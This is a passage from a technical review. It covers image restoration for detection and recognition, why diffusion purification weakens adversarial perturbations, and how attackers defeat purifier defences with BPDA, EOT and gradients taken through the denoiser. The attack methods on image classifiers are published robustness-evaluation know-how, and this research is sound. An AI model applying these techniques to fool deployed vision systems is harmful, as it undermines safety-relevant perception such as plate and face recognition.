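| 50–60° | about 97% | about the same |
| 60–70° | 48.8% | 92.8% |
| 70–80° | 33.3% | 90.8% |

The share of all plates beyond 45 degrees that HyperLPR3 read without error rose from 42.5% to 80.8%. The test plates were new to the U-Net, but it had trained on the same simulated distortion. Real photos taken at an angle also have motion blur, dirt and poor light.

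The later studies had more lost accuracy to recover than the earlier ones. Rain reduced the mAP of Hnewa and Radha's detectors by 12% and 6%, while the simulated degradations reduced that of YOLO11s by about half. In the plate experiment, the gain from restoration also depended on how much accuracy had been lost, with no gain at 50–60 degrees and a very large one beyond 60. The newer restorers also have better networks and were trained on degradations that closely matched those in the test. None of these studies separates the effects of these three differences.

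### What restoration loses and what it makes up

Information theory puts a limit on what any restorer can do. Let x be the degraded image, y the correct label and f the restorer. Then

$$I(y;\,f(x)) \;\le\; I(y;\,x)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Once training is over, f cannot learn anything about the scene that isn't already in x. A perception model that made perfect use of degraded images would therefore gain nothing from restoration. Real models do gain, because they have mostly trained on clean images and use degraded ones badly. The gain depends on how badly, and whatever f discards or alters counts against it.

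Smoothing is one way to lose information. Many restorers train to minimise the squared difference between their output and the clean original. The output that minimises this on average is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the degraded one:

$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x_{\text{clean}} \mid x\,]$$

If a raindrop hides the exact position of an edge, averaging the possible edges gives a gradual ramp. Hnewa and Radha observed that the derainers smoothed object edges, and they show objects that the detectors found in the rainy image but missed after deraining. They didn't vary the smoothing on its own, so it is a plausible but untested explanation for the missed objects. They also report that the derainers often failed to remove natural raindrops because they were trained on synthetic rain, mostly over static scenes. In such cases the derained image has both leftover rain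 and weaker edges.

Restored images can also be unlike anything in the perception model's training data. Plate-reading software usually has a detector that locates the plate and a recogniser that reads it. When Adamenko and colleagues gave cropped plates to such a detector, it accepted about 5% of the restored crops and 38% of the degraded ones. They explain that restored crops lack the border and texture that the detector relies on. The recogniser could still use the restored plates, and the gains in the table above come from calling it directly. The check was informal and had no stated sample size, but the wide gap suggests that adding a restorer to a finished pipeline can make a later stage fail. Classifiers also lose accuracy on diffusion output, and fine-tuning on such output recovered some of it, which points to the same problem.

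The main risk with generative restorers, such as diffusion models and generative adversarial networks, is that they may invent detail. They avoid blur by producing one plausible sharp image instead of the mean of many. If the degraded image doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit, a generative restorer may still draw a clear one, possibly the wrong one. Adamenko and colleagues show a diffusion model turning the leading 1 of a plate number into a 9.

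One study compared five restorers on real licence plates that had been distorted to steep angles. On the older Brazilian plate design, a specialised reader read every character correctly on 63.2% of unrestored plates. This rose to 86.1% after restoration with Restormer, a transformer trained on pixel differences, and fell to 53.6% after restoration with a diffusion model. On Chinese plates, the study measured the share of the grid of viewing angles that lay within the limit of reliable reading. A U-Net raised this share from 0.445 to 0.600, while the diffusion model left it almost unchanged at 0.453. A generative adversarial network reduced it to 0.050 because it drew wrong characters even on plates that had been readable before.

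A blurred digit is a safer failure here than a sharp wrong one, because a confidence check can reject the blurred digit, while the sharp one looks like a good reading. On simulated plates, the diffusion model's limit of reliable reading was close to those of the other restorers, but within that limit there were many more small regions where it failed.

Restoring faces carries a similar risk. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, studied face recognition in long-distance video, where turbulent air blurs and warps the picture. They note that restorers rely on what faces usually look like, such as being smooth and symmetrical, with features in typical places. But a person's identity lies partly in how their face differs from this. In one of their examples, the restored face looks clearly better, but its similarity score drops.

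### Why PSNR and SSIM are unreliable guides

Restoration papers usually rank methods by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR is a rescaled form of the mean squared error (MSE) between the restored image and the clean original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, and equals 1 when the images are identical. It doesn't take into account what a perception model will do with the image.

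PSNR depends only on the size of the error, but a classifier is also sensitive to the error's direction, as the truck example in the first section showed.

PSNR also averages over the whole frame, while the objects that matter may be tiny. Suppose a derainer shifts every pixel of a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall by 50 levels, and restores the rest of a 1920 by 990 picture perfectly. The PSNR would be about 47 decibels, well above the best average of 33 in the deraining tests of Li and colleagues.

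A derainer can score well on image quality and still make detection worse. In tests by Li and colleagues, DDN raised PSNR on simulated rain and mist from 26.8 to 33.0 but lowered YOLO-V3's mAP on both sets of real images. PSNR can't be computed for real rain, because there is no clean original to compare with. Some quality scores don't need an original, but they found only a fairly weak correlation between these scores and mAP.

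Guo, Wang and colleagues report the opposite case, in which the pictures became much worse but recognition hardly changed. They fine-tuned a restorer using only the face recogniser's loss. PSNR fell from 31.94 to 15.69, meaning the typical error per colour value grew from about 6 levels to about 42. The system accepted 63.5% of genuine matches before fine-tuning and 63.6% after.

On licence plates, however, PSNR and SSIM track recognition well. On simulated plates restored with Restormer, Adamenko and colleagues found that character accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with PSNR and 0.98 with SSIM. For the diffusion model, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.95. A plate crop contains little except the characters, so most pixel errors affect them. The correlations were also calculated across viewing angles, and both image quality and character accuracy fall as the view gets steeper. In the drone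 study of Zhang and colleagues, PSNR and mAP also rank the three restorers in the same order.

PSNR and SSIM can help choose between versions of a restorer when the task and the type of damage stay fixed, but they are much weaker evidence that restoring an image is better than leaving it alone. Zhou and colleagues compare more than 30 dehazing methods on five datasets using twelve measures of visual quality and colour accuracy, and report that recent designs improve SSIM by 12% to 18%. A separate test is needed to show whether a detector would find more objects in the dehazed images.

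### Training restoration for recognition

If image quality is the wrong target, the obvious remedy is to train the restorer on the recognition error itself. An early version of this was the 2017 denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which learned to match a classifier's internal responses instead of pixels. Guo, Wang and colleagues tested several versions on long-distance face video, using three measures:

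- Accepted matches are the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people.
- Top-20 searches are the share of searches in which the right person is among the first 20 results.
- Missed searches are the share of searches for enrolled people that fail when 1% of searches for people who aren't enrolled return a false match.

| Pipeline | Accepted matches (higher is better) | Top-20 searches (higher is better) | Missed searches (lower is better) |
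|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 62.6% | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| Restorer trained separately | 63.5% | 86.5% | 51.6% |
| Restorer fine-tuned on recognition loss only | 63.6% | 86.8% | 52.5% |
| Separate restorer, clean videos skipped | 63.3% | 86.9% | 49.9% |
| Clean videos skipped, restorer trained jointly | 64.1% | 87.4% | 49.9% |

The separately trained restorer improves one measure and worsens two. Fine-tuning it on recognition loss alone increases missed searches further. Guo, Wang and colleagues suspect that the restorer overfitted to a small set of training videos with little variety and lost its ability to restore images.

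Their joint training keeps the recognition loss and adds a penalty for drifting away from the original restorer. They make two copies of it, freeze one (f₀) and train the other (f) with

$$L = L_{\text{recognition}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_0(x) - f(x)\rVert_1$$

The second term needs no clean original, so the method can learn from real degraded video. The weight λ balances the terms. Recognition was best at λ = 600 and image quality at about 1,000. In each training step, the system restores the video, moves the face to a standard position, and passes it to the recogniser. The error must be backpropagated through all three stages, including the repositioning. Moving the face into position before restoring it is simpler but worked less well, probably because the restorer then receives a tight crop without its surroundings.

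Joint training added 0.8 points to accepted matches and 0.5 to top-20 searches, and left missed searches unchanged. The improvement in missed searches came from a small classifier that lets about 70% of the already clean videos bypass the restorer. Compared with no restoration, the whole system improved accepted matches by 1.5 points, top-20 searches by 0.2 and missed searches by 1.3. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

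Changing the recogniser's training data had a much larger effect. In a separate test, a recogniser that Guo, Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary face photographs, with the usual variations in colour and cropping, had a top-20 score of 65.1%. Adding low-quality faces to the training data raised the score to 73.9%. Restoring the test images added 2.1 points for the first recogniser but only 0.6 for the second. This is what we would expect from the information argument, since a recogniser that already handles degraded images has less to gain from a restorer. Training on restored copies as well raised accepted matches from 32.6% to 35.2% but lowered the top-20 score slightly, to 73.2%.

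For rain, Hnewa and Radha tried two ways of adapting the detector instead of the picture. In the first, they trained Faster R-CNN and YOLO-V3 on labelled clear pictures that a generative network had made rainy. This raised mAP in real rain by only about 0.1 points for both detectors. In the second, they also used unlabelled rainy pictures to train Faster R-CNN to produce internal features that don't depend on the weather, which raised mAP by 0.2 points. Some classes improved more, such as pedestrians for YOLO-V3 (from 32.1 to 34.2 with generated rain), and others got worse. These gains are very small, but all three derainers lowered mAP on the same pictures, and a retrained detector adds no processing time per image.

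Where retraining isn't possible, a system can still restore only the images that need it. Adamenko and colleagues suggest first estimating a plate's viewing angle, which takes little compute, and running the restorer only on steep views. At 45 degrees or less, restoration helped Tesseract, a general-purpose text reader, get more individual characters right but lowered the share of Chinese plates it got entirely right from 54.2% to 47.6%.

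## How does diffusion purification weaken an adversarial perturbation?

DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise may drown out the attacker's perturbation, but removing the noise does not bring back the clean image. Yuezhang and Wei found that purified images are further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. They attribute the protection instead to the purifier shrinking the differences between similar inputs and to its randomness, which gives the attacker poor gradients.

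### The DiffPure procedure

DiffPure needs an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model trained on clean images. Nie and colleagues measure diffusion time on a continuous scale from 0 (the image) to 1 (almost pure noise), so t = 0.1 corresponds to step 100 of 1,000.

1. Choose the purification depth t*. For the main tests, Nie and colleagues used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and 0.15 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.
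2. Add all the noise at once with the forward formula from the first section, which gives the noisy image x(t*). In continuous time, the factor a is

$$a(t) = \exp\!\Big(-\!\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\Big)$$

3. Go back from t* to 0 in small steps of length Δ, with fresh Gaussian noise z at every step:

$$x(t-\Delta) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\;z$$

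4. Give the result to the classifier.

The function s_θ is the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. It is the U-Net's noise estimate with the sign reversed and a different scale. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) uses the same set-up with Δ = 0.001, so it needs 100 passes through the U-Net at t* = 0.1 and 150 at t* = 0.15. Processing time therefore grows in proportion to t*.

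The noise rate β(t) rises linearly, usually from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1 this gives the same noise as step 100 in the first section, with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale. A perturbation of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale is 16/255, or 0.063, on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large. Yuezhang and Wei's measurements agree with this. After 100 noising steps, their CIFAR-10 images were at a Euclidean distance of 8.98 from the clean ones on the 0 to 1 scale. That is 0.16 per colour value, or 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale.

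The size of the noise alone doesn't explain why DiffPure works, even though the noise is five times as large as the perturbation. In the truck example from the first section, an attacker with an 8-level limit shifted the classifier's weighted sum by about 24,600 times the size of one weight. Gaussian noise of 41 levels shifts the same sum by only about 2,300 times the size of one weight, because most of its effects cancel. The perturbation therefore affects this simple linear classifier about ten times as strongly as the noise does. Real networks aren't linear, and noise can also disrupt a perturbation by moving the image to a place where the network responds differently.

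### How deep to purify

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes what the picture shows. When Nie and colleagues increased the noise level t* on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Robust accuracy peaked at t* = 0.075 for attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, at 0.1 for attacks with a limit on the total Euclidean change, and at 0.15 for attacks that shift pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. They infer that stronger perturbations need more noise.

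The best depth also varies with the attack method, even at the same budget. With a different attack at 8/255, increasing t* from 0.075 to 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. A defender has to choose t* without knowing the attack in advance. Robust accuracy was much lower in later tests with stronger attacks, so these figures are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how much protection purification gives or exactly where robust accuracy peaks.

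How deeply an image can be diffused without much loss of accuracy depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Nie and colleagues classified CelebA-HQ portraits only by whether the person wears glasses. Accuracy on unattacked portraits was still 93.8% at t* = 0.5, where an image keeps about 28% of its contrast. Telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart requires much more detail. Amerehi and Healy purified clean ImageNet images at t* = 0.15 and reported average drops in accuracy of 8.6% for a ResNet-50, 5.6% for a vision transformer (ViT) and 6.8% for Swin-B.

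### Does purification bring back the clean image?

The original explanation, stated most directly in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), is that the added noise submerges the perturbation and the reverse process removes both, because a model trained on clean images tends to move noisy images towards clean ones. In the DiffPure paper, which appeared the same month, Nie and colleagues support a similar view with two theorems.

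The first theorem concerns whole collections of images. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, never increases:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) \le 0$$

The theorem is correct, but it holds for almost any two collections of images, such as photos of cats and photos of dogs. Adding noise makes the two collections more alike, so the theorem can't explain why purification would remove the perturbation but keep the object.

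The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\!\beta(s)\,ds$$

Here ε_a is the perturbation, C_δ depends on δ and the number of colour values, and C_s is an assumed limit on the size of the score. The last two terms grow with t*, which is a reason to keep the depth small. However, the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where it equals the size of the perturbation, so it can't show that purification moves an image closer to its clean version. It is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the middle term alone is about eight times the size of the largest allowed perturbation.

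Yuezhang and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, purified them with 100 steps, and measured how far the results were from the clean originals. They tested three versions of the purifier. The standard version adds noise and removes it with the random reverse process of Ho and colleagues. The reverse-only version skips the initial noise and runs the reverse process on the attacked image itself. The deterministic version leaves out the fresh noise during the reverse process.

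| Purifier | Distance before | Distance after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 | 3.64 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 | 3.08 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| Deterministic | 1.08 | 2.81 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

With the standard purifier, the typical error per colour value grew from about 5 levels to about 17. On ImageNet, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. The result doesn't depend on the attack, because the purifier replaces fine detail whether or not anyone has tampered with it. For CIFAR-10 images with random changes of up to 8 levels, the distance also rose, from 1.00 to 3.60.

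The diffusion model removes noise if there is enough of it. When Yuezhang and Wei added random changes of up to 64 levels, purification reduced the distance from 8.0 to 5.3. An adversarial perturbation is so small that the purifier adds more change than it removes.

An image could move away from its original in pixel distance while its meaning becomes clearer, so Yuezhang and Wei also compared the images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. At depths of 10 to 50 steps, purification did bring attacked images closer to their originals in this space. At 100 steps, the usual depth for CIFAR-10, the standard purifier moved them further away.

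Better evidence supports the idea that purified images become more like clean images in general. Yuezhang and Wei found that purification reduced the Fréchet inception distance from clean images, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. But the size of this distance doesn't predict robustness. When the reverse-only purifier went from 20 steps to 150, the distance rose from 0.150 to 0.201, so the purified images became less like clean ones. Robust accuracy still rose from 3.5% to 43.0%, under an attack that used the same random numbers as the test.

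### How the purifier shrinks differences

In their alternative explanation, Yuezhang and Wei first fix the purifier's random numbers, ξ, so that the purifier becomes a function f_ξ that always gives the same output for the same image. It turns the clean image x₀ into f_ξ(x₀), which they call the anchor point. The anchor is some distance from x₀, but this does little harm if the classifier still labels the anchor correctly. Robustness depends on how far a perturbation can move the output away from the anchor.

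Purifying many slightly different versions of a clean image with the same random numbers ξ reduced their average distance from their centre from 1.00 to 0.24. Purifying a single clean image many times with different random numbers spread the outputs to a radius of 3.28, and varying the image as well hardly changed this. Measured by variance, the purifier's randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the small changes to the input did.

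The compression rate expresses the shrinkage as a number. For a perturbation η,

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\lVert f_\xi(x_0+\eta) - f_\xi(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

A rate of 1 means the purifier passes on differences at full size, and 0 means it removes them. Averaging over random perturbations gives the expected compression rate, which takes little compute to estimate because it requires no attack or gradients. On CIFAR-10, the expected rate hardly changed between perturbations of 2 and 16 levels. The next table compares this rate with robust accuracy at 8/255, again with the same random numbers in the attack and the test. Rows are ordered from weakest to strongest shrinkage.

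| Expected compression rate | Robust accuracy | Purifier | Depth (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 0.1% | Deterministic | 10 |
| 0.552 | 0.1% | Standard | 10 |
| 0.499 | 0.4% | Deterministic | 20 |
| 0.461 | 0.6% | Reverse-only | 10 |
| 0.420 | 1.0% | Standard | 20 |
| 0.364 | 2.2% | Deterministic | 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5% | Reverse-only | 20 |
| 0.299 | 8.6% | Standard | 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9% | Deterministic | 100 |
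| 0.248 | 18.5% | Reverse-only | 50 |
| 0.241 | 15.6% | Deterministic | 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7% | Standard | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3% | Standard | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9% | Reverse-only | 100 |
| 0.177 | 43.0% | Reverse-only | 150 |

All 15 combinations lie close to a single S-shaped curve of robust accuracy against rate. For example, the standard purifier at 150 steps has a rate of 0.201 and a robust accuracy of 35.3%, while the reverse-only purifier at 100 steps has a rate of 0.195 and a robust accuracy of 34.9%. There is almost no protection until the rate falls below about 0.3.

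The shape of the curve comes from the classifier. Every image has a smallest perturbation that makes the classifier fail. If a purifier shrinks perturbations to 0.231 of their size, an attack with a budget of 8 levels should do about as much damage as an attack of 1.8 levels on the classifier alone. We can therefore predict robust accuracy as the share of images that need a perturbation larger than 1.8 levels to make the classifier fail. At 100 steps, the prediction is 26.0% for the standard purifier (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for reverse-only (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for the deterministic version (measured 10.9%). The predictions are close for a method that never attacks the purifier, although two of the three are too optimistic.

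### Which directions shrink

Yuezhang and Wei explain the shrinkage with a simple model, in which images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score then always points back towards the mean, and a small step of size h along it gives

$$x' = x - h\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

If two inputs differ only along a direction in which images have variance σ², each purification step of size h multiplies their difference by 1 − h/σ². With h = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the factor is 0.99, and 82% of the difference remains after 20 steps. With σ² = 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and only 12% remains. Purification therefore mostly removes differences that are rare among natural images and keeps the common ones.

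Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have colour values, so a random perturbation lies almost entirely in directions along which purification shrinks it. In the actual diffusion model, Yuezhang and Wei found that this shrinkage was strong at the start of the reverse process and weakened as the remaining difference lay increasingly along directions in which images do vary. Similarly, on common corruptions, diffusion models replace speckle but leave fog, which looks like an ordinary property of a scene.

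An attacker can look for a direction in which the purifier shrinks differences less than average. Suppose, for example, that an image has 3,072 colour values and that the purifier, with its random numbers fixed, multiplies differences by 0.2 in every direction except one, u, where it multiplies them by 0.6. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to u, 0.3 from the anchor. The attacker may add a perturbation of length 1.

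A random perturbation typically has a component of 0.018 along the weak direction u. Purification reduces this component to 0.011 and the length of the whole perturbation to about 0.2, so the image stays well inside the boundary. A perturbation entirely along u moves the purified image by 0.6, and the classifier misclassifies it. The expected compression rate is 0.20 to two decimal places, with or without the weak direction. A random perturbation would need a component of at least 0.5 along u to cross the boundary, about 28 times the typical size, so random testing would practically never find the error.

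The ImageNet results suggest that real purifiers have such weak directions. Yuezhang and Wei predict a robust accuracy of 42.2% for the standard purifier from its expected rate of 0.147, but an attack with fixed random numbers reduced accuracy to 29.5%. Clean accuracy also differed between the two tests (73.6% and 68.5%), but by too little to explain the whole gap.

### How much of the protection comes from randomness

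DiffPure normally draws new random numbers for every image, which strongly affects its measured robustness. Nie and colleagues ran the same diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at the same depth with a random and a deterministic reverse process. Robust accuracy was 70.6% with the random process and 39.9% with the deterministic one, although the deterministic process had slightly higher clean accuracy (90.8% versus 89.0%). They attributed the difference in robustness to randomness and suggested drawing t* at random too.

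Randomness could help in two ways. It could make the pipeline harder to fool, or it could make effective perturbations harder to find without reducing their number. Yuezhang and Wei separate the two by splitting measured robustness into

$$\text{Robust}[f] = \text{Robust}[f_{\xi}] + \text{Residual}$$

The first term is robust accuracy when the attack and the test use the same random numbers, so the attacker optimises against the function that will process the image. The residual is the extra accuracy when the random numbers differ. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and 200 ImageNet images at 4/255.

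| Random numbers in attack and test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Different, attacker averages gradients over 15 runs | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| The same | 23.7% | 29.5% |

When the random numbers match, the robust accuracy in the first row falls by about two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by a little over half on ImageNet. The ImageNet attack used approximate gradients because exact ones would have taken too long to compute, so a stronger attack might lower the 29.5% further. Clean accuracy hardly changed when the random numbers were fixed, so the drop in robust accuracy did not come from the chosen numbers making the purifier worse.

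They also computed perturbations with one fixed set of random numbers and tested them with another. Accuracy rose to 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, slightly above the values in the first row. The best perturbations for two different sets of random numbers have a correlation of only 0.08, so an attack computed for one run of the purifier is nearly unrelated to the best attack on the next. Averaging gradients over many runs raises the correlation with the best perturbation to only 0.17. In the invented example, a perturbation with a correlation of 0.17 with u would move the purified image only 0.10 towards a boundary 0.3 away.

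This explanation assumes that a perturbation works only if enough of it points in the adversarial direction. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on the classifier alone by gradually rotating random perturbations towards the adversarial one, at constant length, for each of 1,000 images. Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from 75% to 25% while the share of the adversarial direction in the mixture rose by about 0.11. With the purifier in place, attacks that correlated better with the best perturbation also did more damage. But none of the attacks with different random numbers had a correlation above about 0.2, so the relation between 0.2 and 1 is supported mainly by theory.

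An attacker normally can't know the defender's random numbers, and researchers disagree about whether results from attacks that use the same random numbers as the defender describe a realistic threat. These results do show that, on any given run, most images have a successful perturbation within the budget. The remaining protection depends on how hard it is to find a perturbation that works on a run the attacker can't predict.

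### Is the forward noise necessary?

On images, the forward noise contributes little to the shrinkage of the perturbation. With fixed random numbers, the noising step adds the same noise to the clean and attacked versions of an image and multiplies the difference between them by only about 0.95 at t* = 0.1. The reverse process accounts for nearly all the remaining shrinkage. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests at 100 steps, skipping the forward noise raised robust accuracy from 23.7% to 34.9% and clean accuracy from 85.5% to 87.2%. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) also reports that DiffPure is more robust without the forward process, and argues that researchers had adopted it from image generation without testing whether purification needs it.

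*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse for speech. It tested AudioPure, a version of DiffPure for sound, on a system that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. The attack raised it from 1.25% to 69.35%. Purification with a single noising and denoising step reduced it to 3.85%. The noising step alone reduced it to 4.05% in about a tenth of the processing time. Scaling the recording down as the forward process does, but without adding noise, had no effect.

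The attacks probably explain the difference. Bai and colleagues computed the perturbations in this comparison without the purifier, so the noise only had to disrupt a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. The speech system also coped well with the small amount of noise added in one step, with an equal error rate of 2.80% on unattacked recordings. An image classifier can't be expected to cope with the noise at t* = 0.1, and Nie and colleagues note that the noisy image can't be classified directly. Images therefore need the reverse process even where the noise alone would disrupt the perturbation.

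## How does an attacker optimise through the denoiser?

A small example shows why an attack has to include the denoiser. Suppose an attacker can change two features of an image, by amounts a and b. The classifier gives the correct label as long as this score is positive:

$$\text{score} = 0.8 - (a + 3b)$$

The perturbation must satisfy √(a² + b²) ≤ 1. The denoiser sets b to zero and leaves a unchanged, so the score of the whole system is 0.8 − a.

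An attacker who considers only the classifier chooses a ≈ 0.32 and b ≈ 0.95, because b affects the score three times as much as a. This lowers the bare classifier's score to −2.36, but the denoiser then removes b, which raises the score to 0.48 and makes the label correct again. An attacker who accounts for the denoiser sets a = 1 and b = 0. The score is then −0.2 and the system fails, even though this perturbation is much weaker against the bare classifier.

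In a real pipeline nobody tells the attacker which changes the denoiser removes. The attacker learns this from the gradient of the loss L through the denoiser f and the classifier g:

$$\nabla_x L\big(g(f(x))\big) = J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(g(u)\big)\Big|_{u=f(x)}$$

The matrix J_f describes how each output value of the denoiser changes with each input value. In the example, it turns the classifier's gradient (1, 3) into (1, 0). The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along this new gradient and moves back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. If J_f is wrong, the attack can fail even when the defence is weak.

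### The early purifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that the gradient through the purifier and classifier together is often enough to defeat a smooth, differentiable purifier. It cites Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 work on MagNet, a defence that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen introduced that year and that cleaned images with autoencoders. The U-Net denoiser of Liao and colleagues is also differentiable. Athalye and Carlini attacked it together with its classifier, using existing techniques, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

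PixelDefend was harder to attack, and its designers thought that gradients through its long purification procedure would vanish. The 2018 attack avoided this problem by replacing PixelDefend's gradient with a simple approximation, and it cut accuracy to 9%. PixelDefend also added no robustness to a classifier that had already been adversarially trained.

Attacks on Defense-GAN were less successful. The first attack searched for perturbed digits that the generator can produce. An ideal Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, and so give no protection against it. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and returns a slightly different image, which often made the attack fail. A second attack used a stand-in gradient and succeeded on only 45% of the digits.

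### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model was still vulnerable but an attacker could no longer find the weakness by following its gradient. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partly.

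Gradients can become useless in three ways. A step such as rounding has no useful derivative. A random defence gives a different gradient on every run. In a very long chain of calculations, the gradient can shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a very small change to the input usually leaves the output exactly as it was. BPDA runs the real purifier forwards, but replaces J_f in the gradient with the derivative of a simpler function that behaves similarly. If a purifier returns nearly the image it received, the simplest choice is the identity function:

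$$\nabla_x L\big(g(f(x))\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(g(u)\big)\Big|_{u=f(x)}$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the input, which treats the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them. The forward pass has to use the real purifier. Against PixelDefend, an attack that used the approximation in both passes was completely ineffective. The identity approximation was good enough to defeat JPEG compression and reduced colour depth.

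Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. It averages the gradient over K runs with different random numbers ξ:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(g(f_{\xi}(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(g(f_{\xi_k}(x))\big)$$

One of the nine defences randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, measured 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking a much larger set was computationally impossible. EOT, which averages gradients over random transformations, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if all ten random runs gave the wrong label. Averaging helps the attacker less against diffusion purification, where Yuezhang and Wei found that the best perturbations for two different runs are almost unrelated.

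Some test results are signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attacker's success, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

A defence can still have misleading gradients without showing any of these signs.

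### Why the identity fits diffusion badly

Diffusion purifiers are differentiable, but computing their full gradient takes so much memory that many early papers used BPDA as the strongest practical attack. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, an attack using the gradient through a shortened version of DiffPure lowered robust accuracy by about 35 percentage points more than BPDA did.

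In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on response maps, which show how different purifiers alter a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression return something close to the input. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even when there is no adversarial perturbation to remove, so the identity function approximates them poorly. The maps only illustrate this on one image, and they don't measure the error in the gradient.

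In the toy example, such an error ruins the attack. With the identity as a stand-in, the gradient always points along (1, 3), so the attacker finds the same perturbation as before and the score stays at 0.48. If the budget instead limited a and b separately to 1, the attacker would set both to 1 and succeed. An attack with a separate limit on every colour value can therefore succeed even if the gradient's components have the wrong size, as long as their signs are right. In a diffusion purifier, each output pixel depends on many input pixels, so the signs can be wrong too.

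Wang and colleagues also tested 500 ImageNet-type images with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They computed perturbations with a small three-step diffusion purifier in front of the classifier, once using the identity as the purifier's gradient and once using its real gradient. They then tried the same perturbations on eight other purifiers. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels.

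| Purifier | No attack | Attack on classifier alone | Identity as gradient | Real gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
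| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

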